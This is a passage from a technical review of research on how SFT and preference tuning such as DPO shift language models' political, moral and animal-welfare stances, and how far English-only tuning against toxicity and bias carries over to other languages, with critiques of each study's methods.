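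Bhatia and colleagues report that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly instils those it does not. Their results for Qwen 3 4B support this. The stance DPO trained towards rose by an average of 0.44 when that stance was support and 0.23 when it was opposition. Their results for Llama 3 3B do not, with averages of 0.42 for support and 0.49 for opposition.

Differences in starting percentages may explain much of the variation between topics. An increase of 3 in log-odds raises a stance from 40% to 93%, but the same increase raises a stance that starts at 2% to only 29%, which looks like a partial failure.

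The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than it looks from the table. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In theory, though, PPO and DPO optimise the same penalised objective, and PPO's penalty was weaker here (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.1 for DPO). The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. These settings are standard for each method, so the table is a fair guide to common practice, but it doesn't show that PPO or SimPO would move stances so little at DPO's learning rate.

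Another set of results suggests that PPO can move stances. PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 when the starting model had been trained with SFT on Alpaca. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in this condition, apparently by mistake, so the magnitudes are reliable for at most one of the two models.

### When preferences point in both directions

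A wide gap within each pair is not enough if the pairs disagree with one another. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the pairs on some question prefer agreement to disagreement, and the rest prefer the reverse. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward difference of $\log(q/(1-q))$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the push that DPO aims for:

$$k = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When the preference pairs split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, they exert no net push, so the ideal DPO model keeps the stance it started with. SFT on an even mixture of agreeing and disagreeing answers instead trains the model to imitate the mixture, so the ideal SFT model agrees 50% of the time, whatever its starting stance.

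In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these sets to produce eleven versions, ranging from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats, and then trained each version again on every set.

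A second round of SFT made all eleven versions agree equally with the two parties when the new data were close to balanced. DPO on balanced data changed their positions little. It brought the most partisan versions back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party.

The formula suggests roughly how large such a majority must be. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that agrees 1% of the time needs a push of about 4.6 to reach 50%, which takes 61% of the pairs. The formula also implies that modest majorities have large effects. If 60% of pairs favour agreement, a model that starts at 50% should end near 98%. Liu and colleagues found that training amplified majorities in the data, but SFT amplified them too, which would not be expected if it simply imitated the data.

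Value gaps do not explain every change in values. Liu and colleagues also trained small models on larger models' answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems. The small models shifted towards the political, educational or religious group that their teacher favoured, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. This was imitation rather than preference tuning, but it suggests that data without visible opinions may still change a model's values.

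### The spread of simulated survey answers

A training stage can also change how much a model's answers vary. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models play respondents from twelve countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and general outlook, and asked how that person would answer one of six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated respondents differed from one another as much as the real ones did.

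The models include versions of Tulu 3 70B from every training stage. Tulu 3 70B is an open model built on the Llama 3.1 base model, and its final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table also separates WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) from the others.

| Stage | Exact answers predicted | Spread ratio, all | Spread ratio, WEIRD | Spread ratio, other countries |
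|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final model | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

SFT removed about half the spread in the model's answers, and DPO restored very little of it. This fits the finding that SFT causes most of the change and ordinary preference tuning adds little. Some of the lost spread was probably noise, since the base model's answers varied more than people's. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the loss, because the distribution of simulated answers was also further from the real one after SFT than before.

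The same model changed more when DPO used data about values. Ziaei tuned the DPO version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 pairs in which a respondent's own answer was preferred and a different answer to the same question was rejected. The share of exact predictions on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The earlier DPO stage had barely affected either figure.

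*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much repeated answers to the same prompt differed in meaning in two versions of OLMo 3 7B. In the version trained to reason step by step, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the ordinary assistant version, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. These results suggest that the training data help determine which stage has the larger effect, although the two versions also differ in their starting points, because the assistant version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT model.

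Ziaei wrote all the prompts in English, so the study shows what the models predict about Nigerians when prompted in English. It shows that training can reduce the variation in a model's predictions more for some populations than for others, but not what stance the model itself would take in Hausa or Yoruba, or whether English tuning changed that stance. Spread also doesn't measure a stance, since the average answer can stay the same while the variation around it shrinks. Repeating the survey in the respondents' own languages would test whether language matters, though it would still measure predictions about other people.

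### Earlier evidence on languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had already compared models before and after post-training, focusing on languages and countries. The nine models, all now old, have 7 billion parameters and come from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Four are finished chat models, and the other five are earlier stages of those four.

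The tests of multilingual ability covered nine languages. Post-training aimed at English often improved reading comprehension in the other languages and never made it significantly worse. On a second task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tulu 3, and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine.

Ryan and colleagues traced part of the difference to the SFT data, which were less English than commonly assumed. About 13% of Tülu 2's SFT examples were in other languages, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. Tülu 2's gains may therefore come partly from those examples rather than from English transfer alone.

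For opinions, the study compared each model's answers to 245 survey questions with the answers of residents in seven countries. All the post-training procedures moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For example, the Llama 2 base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the United States did not change significantly.

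The opinion test compared one set of answers with those of several populations. It did not compare answers in Arabic with answers in English, so it did not measure whether the model's stance depends on the language of the question. These two results together therefore do not show that English tuning improves other languages while making their values more American. Meta had also not released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company could separate the effect of its SFT from that of its preference tuning.

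Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model on 554 Reddit questions that ask people to name a country, such as which one has the best flag. Averaged over the questions, the reward model's ranking of countries was close to that of Americans in opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 poll. But the language model tuned with those rewards barely shared this ranking, and its own stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral.

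They suggest that questions like these rarely came up during tuning, so the reward model's preferences on them seldom affected training. A reward model may have strong value preferences, some of them from its own pretraining, but these affect the tuned model only if the prompts produce answers whose scores depend on them.

### When no change appears in another language

If tuning a model on UltraFeedback in English doesn't change its Hindi stance on abortion, that doesn't show that values fail to transfer, because the English stance may hardly have changed either. With 50 questions and five answers to each, which Bhatia and colleagues used for every topic, sampling noise alone can shift the measured share of supporting answers by up to about 9 points in either direction. PPO's 5-point change on abortion would therefore be hard to detect in Hindi even if it transferred completely.

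Transfer should be much easier to detect with the opposed answers. DPO raised opposition to abortion in English by 90 points. If the two languages started at similar levels and half of that change appeared in Hindi, the shift would be around 45 points, far too large to miss. Party manifestos, which Weeber and colleagues used for tuning, also differ widely in values because parties state opposed positions openly.

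Any report of no transfer should include how much English stances changed on the same topics. If English stances changed a lot and Hindi stances did not, the result counts against transfer for that model and training method. If neither changed, the experiment hasn't tested transfer, and the cause is probably in the data or the training. The paired answers may have expressed similar values, few prompts may have raised the topic, the preferences may have cancelled out, or the updates may have been too small.

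The same caution applies to developers who see no change in a model's Hindi stances after routine English preference tuning. Later English tuning could have a much larger effect if the dataset includes many controversial prompts, like the 73,000 that the Apertus team graded against its charter.

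## Political and moral stances trained in English and measured in other languages

Tuning a model on opposing political answers in English shifts its stances in other Western European languages about as much as in English. Weeber and colleagues showed this by tuning two small models on sentences from party manifestos.

There is less evidence for more distant languages. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that a model trained in English lost some of its concern for animals in other languages too, but showed this only for SFT, not for preference tuning. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) trained a much smaller model on ordinary text and found that the resulting changes depended mainly on the test language. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only Weeber and colleagues trained a model towards a chosen stance.

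### English party manifestos and five Western languages

Weeber and colleagues began with 15 chat models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, in most cases with some preference tuning. They call these models "unaligned", meaning only that the researchers had not yet tuned them towards the political left or right. The experiment therefore shows the effect of further English tuning on a finished chat model, rather than the effect of the developer's own preference tuning.

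The six models that passed the consistency tests were Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each produced 516,240 replies per language to reworded versions of the 239 voting-advice statements. The researchers sorted the statements into eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and law and order.

Before the political tuning, stances in German, French, Spanish and Italian did not differ significantly from those in English when averaged over all issues. However, replies in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than replies in English did. In separate analyses of each model, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed significant differences between languages, on environmental protection and the welfare state.

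They then tuned Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 with DPO. Neither model had shown a significant difference between languages, so the experiment tests transfer well but cannot show whether an existing difference would survive tuning in English.

The training sentences came from the Manifesto Corpus, a collection of party election programmes in which political scientists labelled each sentence by topic and position. The researchers used programmes originally written in English, from seven countries including the United States, South Africa and Ireland. Two annotators decided which of the corpus's labels counted for or against each of the eight issues. The researchers sampled 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences and turned each into a question about whether the model agrees. They included each question with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 pairs.

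In each pair, one reply agrees with the sentence and the other disagrees. If the sentence calls for more regulation of markets, the agreeing reply is the preferred one in the left-leaning dataset, and the disagreeing reply is the preferred one in the right-leaning dataset. Half the sentences lean left and half lean right, so a model cannot fit either dataset by agreeing with everything.

The two replies in each pair differ in values about as much as they can, but hardly differ in length or tone. However, the training questions use the same templates as the test questions, so the models were trained on the test format as well as the political stances.

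On most issues, both models moved in the intended direction, and their stances in the other four languages moved with those in English. The tuned versions of Phi-3.5 had no significant differences between languages. After right-leaning tuning, Llama 3.1 had one significant difference, on whether to expand the welfare state. This may be due to chance, because two models, two tuning directions and eight issues make 32 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would be significant even if the languages never differed.

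However, the lack of significant differences elsewhere does not prove that the shifts were equal. Weeber and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores could come from the same distribution. It treats the five languages as independent samples, even though the statements are the same in each. Large differences between statements can therefore hide a small, consistent difference between languages. Some issues also have few statements, with 16 on migration and 19 on law and order. The results make it unlikely that German stances stayed the same while English ones shifted, but smaller differences are still possible.

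Invalid replies increased after tuning, most of all in French, but this does not explain the result either. The score's denominator includes invalid replies, which pull the score towards zero. If 80% of valid replies favoured a policy, the score would be 0.58 at the English rate of valid replies and 0.52 at the French rate. This difference would make transfer look slightly less even across languages than it was. Replies in the wrong language seem to have counted as invalid, so replies that switched to English are unlikely to have been counted as changes in German or French stances.

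Weeber and colleagues also tried choosing the training sentences by the corpus's general left–right score instead of by the eight issues. Stances moved in the same directions but less far. The researchers suspect that too many of these sentences were about topics the test didn't cover.

The researchers also asked the models to write short opinionated texts. The prompts presented four issues as opposed aims, such as rehabilitation and punitive justice. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated the stance of each text. The left-tuned models wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-tuned models the least. But almost all the models still wrote left-leaning texts, so the right-leaning tuning seems to have changed questionnaire answers more than free text.

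The researchers report these scores by model and issue, not by language. The check therefore confirms that tuning affected more than the questionnaire answers, but not that it affected free text in German or Italian.

The cause of the transfer is also uncertain. Weeber and colleagues suggest that English may act as a dominant "first language" inside these models, so tuning in English would spread further than tuning in German. Alternatively, the languages may be so closely linked that tuning in any of them would shift the model's stances in the rest. Repeating the experiment with German or Italian manifestos would help distinguish these explanations.

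### Concern for animals after English post-training

Seawell and colleagues studied a value that a model had already learned and that later training in English weakened. They first mid-trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model, meaning they trained it further between pretraining and post-training, on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassionate reasoning about animals. They then trained copies of this model in English, either for general helpfulness or for coding.

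For SFT, they used 5,000 examples from Dolly, a Databricks set of general instructions and answers, or from Magicoder, a set of programming tasks. They also trained separate copies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers to each prompt (here, three), a reward model scores them, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. All this training was meant to make the model helpful or good at coding, not to change its views on animals.

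The ANIMA test has 114 questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each answer on points such as whether it acknowledges that animals are sentient. In one question, a farmer is thinking of culling wild horses. The model trained on code said culling might be the most effective option but also discussed ethical concerns and humane alternatives, and it scored 100%. The model trained for helpfulness gave only practical advice and scored 0%. So ANIMA measures whether a model considers animals' interests, which is related to a value stance but differs from being for or against culling.

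| Llama 3.1 8B with compassion mid-training | 30 English questions | 84 questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After SFT on helpfulness data | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After SFT on code | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Helpfulness training lowered the score by about 25 points in English and 16 points in the other languages, so a substantial loss carried over. The loss in points was smaller outside English, but it was 41% of the starting score in both cases.

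The English and non-English questions also differ in content. The other languages include Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and several European languages. None has more than ten questions, so none can repeat the full English set of 30, and the lower starting score outside English may come partly from harder questions. With so few questions, results for single languages mean little. In Hebrew, for example, the model trained on code scored 56% and the one trained for helpfulness scored 8%, but a handful of answers could account for most of that gap.

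Part of the loss may reflect a general decline in the model's ability to answer questions, rather than a change in compassion. The model trained on Dolly also fell from 56% to 22% on ANIMA's control questions, and two of 20 inspected answers contained garbled text. Dolly's known quality problems, including typos and factual errors, could have caused such a decline, which could account for some of what carried over to Arabic or Vietnamese.

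Seawell and colleagues conclude that mid-training stores values deeply and in a form that languages share. Their experiment doesn't test this directly because it has no copy of Llama 3.1 without the compassion data, so some or all of the concern for animals measured in other languages could come from ordinary pretraining. They have better evidence that the effects of English SFT reached other languages.

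GRPO, the only training in the study that counts as preference tuning, lowered English compassion further, to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts. These scores cover only the 30 English questions, so they don't show whether the loss carried over to other languages. The helpfulness and coding versions also used different reward models, so the gap between them may not come from the prompts alone.

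All three researchers work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which built the mid-trained model and helped to create ANIMA. An independent replication would be useful because of this affiliation and because the study relies on a single AI judge, which may score some languages more harshly than others. The researchers acknowledge the limits of using one judge and one base model, and have corrected several figures from earlier versions of the paper.

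### Moral reasoning and answers in the wrong language

Seawell and colleagues also tested the SFT-trained models on MORU, a set of 201 morally uncertain scenarios, with 67 each in English, Malay and Hindi. One scenario is about losing patience with a grandmother who has dementia. In a run on the English scenarios alone, the model trained on code scored 71.9% and the one trained for helpfulness scored 46.4%. In a run on all three languages, they scored 51.2% and 52.3% respectively. The researchers conclude that the effect on general moral reasoning does not transfer between languages.

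The scores by language point to a different problem:

| Language in the three-language run | Lead of the model trained on code | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | +2.8 points | 0.23 |
| Malay | −0.8 points | 0.83 |
| Hindi | −5.3 points | 0.11 |

The lead nearly vanished in English too, falling from 25.5 points in the English-only run to 2.8. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2 points, so noise from the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain the drop, and something else must have differed between the runs. Until researchers explain the discrepancy, they have no reliable English effect to test for transfer to Malay or Hindi.

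When prompted in Hindi, the model trained on code answered in Hindi 60% of the time, while the model trained for helpfulness did so 23% of the time. Both models scored 22 to 27 points lower when they answered in Hindi than when they answered in English, so the model trained on code lost more points by answering in Hindi more often.

The two models differ by 37 percentage points in how often they answered in Hindi. Multiplying that by a penalty of 22 to 27 points gives the model trained on code a disadvantage of roughly 8 to 10 points. It trailed by only 5.3, so with equal language consistency it might have led by about 3 to 5 points, similar to its small lead in English. This assumes that the penalty reflects only the language of the answer, and not a tendency for the models to answer harder questions in Hindi.

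The penalty may arise because the models write worse answers in Hindi after training only on English, or because Gemini undervalues Hindi answers. Seawell and colleagues suspect both causes but cannot separate their effects. Native speakers could help by rating a sample of the same answers.

Less than a quarter of the helpfulness-trained model's answers were in Hindi, and only those can show whether English training changed the stance it expresses in Hindi. The language of the answer can also affect its content. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) treats the language of a moral question and the language a model reasons in as separate influences, and describes cases in which the verdict flipped with the language of reasoning.

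The same problem may affect the compassion scores. If the helpfulness-trained model answered many of the Arabic or Hebrew questions in English, part of the loss measured in those languages is its English loss. Measuring language consistency on ANIMA would show how much of the carry-over remains when the model answers in a language other than English.

### Plain-text training in four languages

Choenni and colleagues studied a related question before most current chat models existed. They used mT5, a multilingual Google model trained to fill gaps in text, and did most of their analysis on a version with 0.3 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the smallest model that Weeber and colleagues tuned.

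The model was trained further on sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences were translations of one another, so the tuning language could change while the content stayed the same. The training task was filling in gaps in text, as in pretraining, with no questions and no preferred or rejected answers.

The study measured values with 237 incomplete statements based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages including German, Romanian, Urdu and Vietnamese. One statement is "It is ___ to do interesting work", with the options "important" and "unimportant". The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the higher probability.

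After training on 2,000 sentences, between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the text, the tuning language and the test language. The test language mattered most. After training on 10,000 sentences in a single language, an average of 52% of answers changed in Urdu but only 18% in Romanian. Different answers changed in different test languages, but within each test language, mostly the same answers changed whatever the tuning language. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four tuning languages.

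Choenni and colleagues suggest that the model stores values separately for each language and holds them with different degrees of confidence. They reason that shared values would have changed more similarly across languages. But counting changed answers cannot settle this, because training that has an equal effect in every language can still change more answers in some languages than in others. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of "important" by 1 in every language. If the model started at 0.5 in Urdu and 3 in Romanian, its answer flips in Urdu but not in Romanian. Answers are most likely to flip where the model was nearly undecided, and those questions can differ between languages. Reporting the change in log-odds for each question would be more informative.

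Much of the change probably had little to do with the values in the training text. In a separate test with English news, Choenni and colleagues trained the model on articles from the left-leaning *New Yorker*, the right-leaning Fox News and the more neutral Reuters. Training on Reuters tended to change the most answers. The researchers also estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. When training in two languages had changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. One would expect a larger share if the meaning of those sentences had driven the change.

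After training in a single language, answers in the 13 test languages became more alike, while training in all four languages together preserved more of the differences between them. Monolingual training may shift answers in all the languages in a similar direction, but from different starting points.

### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect transfer:

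| Study | Training | Value gap | Tuning and test languages | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeber and colleagues | DPO on agree/disagree pairs | Very wide | English; tested in five Western European languages | Phi-3.5 (3B) and Llama 3.1 8B, both chat models | Nearly uniform shifts, with one significant exception |
| Seawell and colleagues | SFT; GRPO results on compassion in English only | SFT has no pairs; GRPO did not target compassion | English; compassion tested in more than six languages, moral reasoning in three | Llama 3.1 8B with compassion mid-training | Loss of compassion carried over after SFT; no stable result for moral reasoning |
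| Choenni and colleagues | Gap-filling on plain text | No pairs | Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, plus English news; tested in 13 languages | mT5, 0.3B to 1.2B | Changes depended mainly on the test language |

The training signal is probably the most important difference. In the manifesto experiment, every pair rewarded one side of a political question and penalised the other, so all the updates on an issue pushed the model in roughly the same direction. Wikipedia and Bible sentences have no such target. Training on them still changes the model, and its answers may shift wherever they were easiest to change. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), which did not compare languages, found something similar. Fine-tuning changed models' political scores, but the political content of the training data made no systematic difference.

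SFT, like DPO, can shift stances in a particular direction. In *Value Drifts*, it moved English stances towards those in its examples. Such shifts seem to depend on whether the training data repeatedly take the same position on the test questions.

Distance between languages is a less convincing explanation for the mT5 results. Weeber and colleagues tested only Western languages, while most languages in the mT5 study are not Western. But within that study, answers in Bengali changed less often than answers in German. In the compassion study, the loss also appeared in a group of languages that included Arabic, Chinese and Hebrew, though the test could not measure it precisely for any single language.

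Model size could matter too, but the evidence doesn't show that larger models transfer values more evenly. Choenni and colleagues found more distinct differences between the test languages when they used the 1.2-billion-parameter version of mT5. Bengali and Urdu became more stable than in the smaller versions, and Turkish and Indonesian less so. It isn't known whether that pattern would continue at 8 or 70 billion parameters.

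The clearest way to resolve the disagreement would be to tune one current model on opposed answers and test it in the 13 languages of the mT5 study. If stances moved by similar amounts in log-odds across languages, the earlier variation probably came from the training text and how the researchers counted changes. If they still moved by very different amounts, the model's languages would have to be less closely linked than the manifesto experiment suggests.

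### Beyond Western languages and English tuning

Nobody seems to have repeated the manifesto experiment in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Weeber and colleagues restricted it to Western languages partly because the voting-advice statements concern European politics. They expect a language with little pretraining data to behave much like English, but note that differences in political systems and culture could change the results for languages such as Chinese and Arabic.

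*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages and found systematic variation, with the most left-libertarian answers in English. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. Both studies measured models only after training, so they don't test whether the effects of preference tuning in English transfer to other languages. But their results suggest languages in which researchers could check whether an existing gap remains after preference tuning in English.

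*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) is the closest work in Asian languages, though it used SFT rather than preference tuning. Liu et al. trained small chat models on English conversations set in several cultures, with a larger model writing both speakers' lines. They then had the small models answer translated World Values Survey questions as residents of China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. After training, the answers of all six multilingual models matched those of real respondents better on average.

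Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the six models, gained 1.4 points in correct answers on the translated survey but did not improve in English, so its gain in other languages did not simply carry over from an English gain. The study gives only averages across the languages, so much of the improvement could come from German or Spanish. It also measures how well a model imitates a described person, which could improve without a change in the model's own stance.

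*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides more direct evidence on Chinese. The study compared base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bladon and Bent gave each model short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and measured the answers in log-odds.

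In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, post-training shifted the answers towards China by 3.06 log-odds in English but only 1.94 in Chinese. Bladon and Bent attribute the lower final score in Chinese partly to Qwen already being saturated. That doesn't convincingly explain the smaller shift, because log-odds have no upper limit.

Across the seven models, post-training widened the gap between Chinese and English by an average of 0.20, which was not significantly different from zero. However, individual models showed large changes in opposite directions. The gap moved towards China in Chinese by 0.66 in Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and away from it by 1.12 in Qwen. The French model Mistral 7B changed the most, but its figures are unreliable because the chat version assigned only 9% of its probability to the two answer options in English.

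These comparisons cover each developer's whole post-training process, which may include SFT, preference tuning and data in several languages. They show that post-training can affect languages unevenly, but they cannot show how much of that unevenness would remain after English preference tuning alone.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, come closer to a controlled test with a tuning language other than English. They gave Llama 2 13B, now an old model, additional pretraining on Chinese text that included state-scripted news. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the model trained on 6,400 scripted documents gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons.

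The change spread to other languages and was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. The study's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, shows that general Chinese web text also made answers in Chinese more favourable, though less than scripted news did. Some of the change may therefore come from additional Chinese text of any kind.

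Waight and colleagues link the spread to shared tokens. Chinese and Japanese have many characters in common, so training on Chinese also changes how the model handles parts of Japanese text. The five languages in the manifesto experiment share the Latin alphabet and many word fragments. If shared tokens also help stances spread after preference tuning, English tuning may move stances less in Hindi or Chinese than in these five languages.

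## Uneven transfer of training against toxicity, bias and harmful requests

English-only tuning against toxic text and harmful requests usually changes a model's behaviour in other languages too, but it often works less well in languages with little pretraining text. Researchers have tested these behaviours in more languages than they have tested moral stances, so these tests are the best available evidence of how uneven transfer can be. The same experiments show that smaller models may stop answering in the user's language after tuning, which could also distort measurements of moral stances.

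### Toxic continuations in 17 languages

Earlier studies had mostly found that training models to refuse harmful requests transferred poorly from English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found much better transfer for training against toxicity, which covers insults, threats, obscenity and similar abuse. They used DPO to tune six models on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same passage, with the non-toxic one marked as preferred.

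They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Perspective, an automatic scorer from Google, rated the toxicity of every continuation. The table shows the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before English DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
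| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

This measure is strict because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough for a prompt to count as a failure. If every prompt carried the same risk, a score of 46.8% would mean that only about 2.5% of mGPT's continuations were toxic.

All six models are now old, and mGPT is very small. The larger models improved less, but this may be due to how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues retrained every parameter of the two smallest models, but for the others they trained only a small add-on with less than 2% as many parameters as the model. When they used the same kind of add-on for the smaller BLOOM model, it also stayed more toxic than the fully retrained version.

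The averages hide differences between languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

### Why English pairs can reduce toxicity in Korean

Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside mGPT. Each of its 24 layers contains 8,192 small units called neurons, and together the neurons in a layer add the following to the model's internal representation of the text:

$$\sum_j f(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

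Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the current representation, a long list of numbers, and $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to. If the two match well, the function $f$ gives a large positive number, called the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds $\mathbf{w}_j$, multiplied by its activation, which makes certain next words more likely.

The researchers looked for neurons that promote toxicity by training a simple classifier on English comments and picking the 100 neurons whose $\mathbf{w}_j$ best matched its toxic direction. Thirty-six of these were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Several of the 36 promote related words in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic.

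When the researchers lowered the activations of these 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO also made the same neurons less active in every language. Together, these results are good evidence that a shared mechanism caused at least part of the effect. However, the researchers found the neurons with English comments and English prompts, so they would have missed any that promote toxicity only in Korean.

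A neuron responds only when $\mathbf{h}$ matches its pattern, so transfer should be weaker in languages that the model represents differently from English. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 toxic prompts and their translations. For each translation, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar representation was the original. Toxicity fell more in languages with more correct matches, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

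Spanish, Dutch, German and other Romance and Germanic languages had the best matches and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech changed least, but they also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation can't show whether similar representations matter in themselves or only reflect how much text the model has seen in each language.

### Bias and toxicity respond to different training

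In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) compared SFT with DPO across 20 languages. They began with seven chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and dropped three because, even before further tuning, they too often answered in the wrong language. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered non-English prompts in the same language only 15% of the time. The four remaining models were Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

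Two of the three social bias tests use pairs of sentences in which only one expresses a stereotype. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. On one of these tests, Gemma 2 9B started at an average of 62% in languages other than English.

SFT reduced bias in nearly every case. It used about 95,000 English sentences from a dataset called Panda, in which annotators had changed the gender, race or age of the people mentioned. For example, "women like shopping" might become "men like shopping". DPO reduced bias on all three tests only for the two Aya models, but its dataset had just 1,100 pairs. SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs did not reduce bias effectively either, so Panda's size and content may explain the reduction in bias better than the training method does.

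The results for toxicity allow a fairer comparison, because Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same data for both methods. They took Li and colleagues' pairs and trained one copy of each model to imitate the preferred continuations and another with DPO on the full pairs. The scores below are the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations in languages other than English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

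| Model | Before | After SFT on preferred continuations | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.481 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

SFT made all four models more toxic, while DPO made them less toxic, though only slightly for Gemma. One likely reason is that SFT raises the probability of acceptable text without training the model against toxic text. SFT may also have weakened the chat models' earlier safety training. After DPO, the models often continued an abusive prompt as if it were a quotation in a news report, without adding further abuse.

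Transfer also varied with the type of bias, in ways that a language's distance from English doesn't explain. After SFT on Panda, Llama 3.1 showed less racial bias in English, Korean and Turkish, but not in French or German. On a question-answering test, average bias across the models fell more in Dutch and Turkish than in English. The tests mostly contain translated American stereotypes, so some of this variation may come from how familiar those stereotypes are to speakers of each language.

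### Predicting which languages benefit least

Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly failed to replicate the finding that similar sentence representations predict transfer. The best predictor of the fall in toxicity was a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. In the table below, a positive correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages with a higher value of the predictor.

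| Model | Similarity of sentence representations | Share of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.47 | −0.04 |

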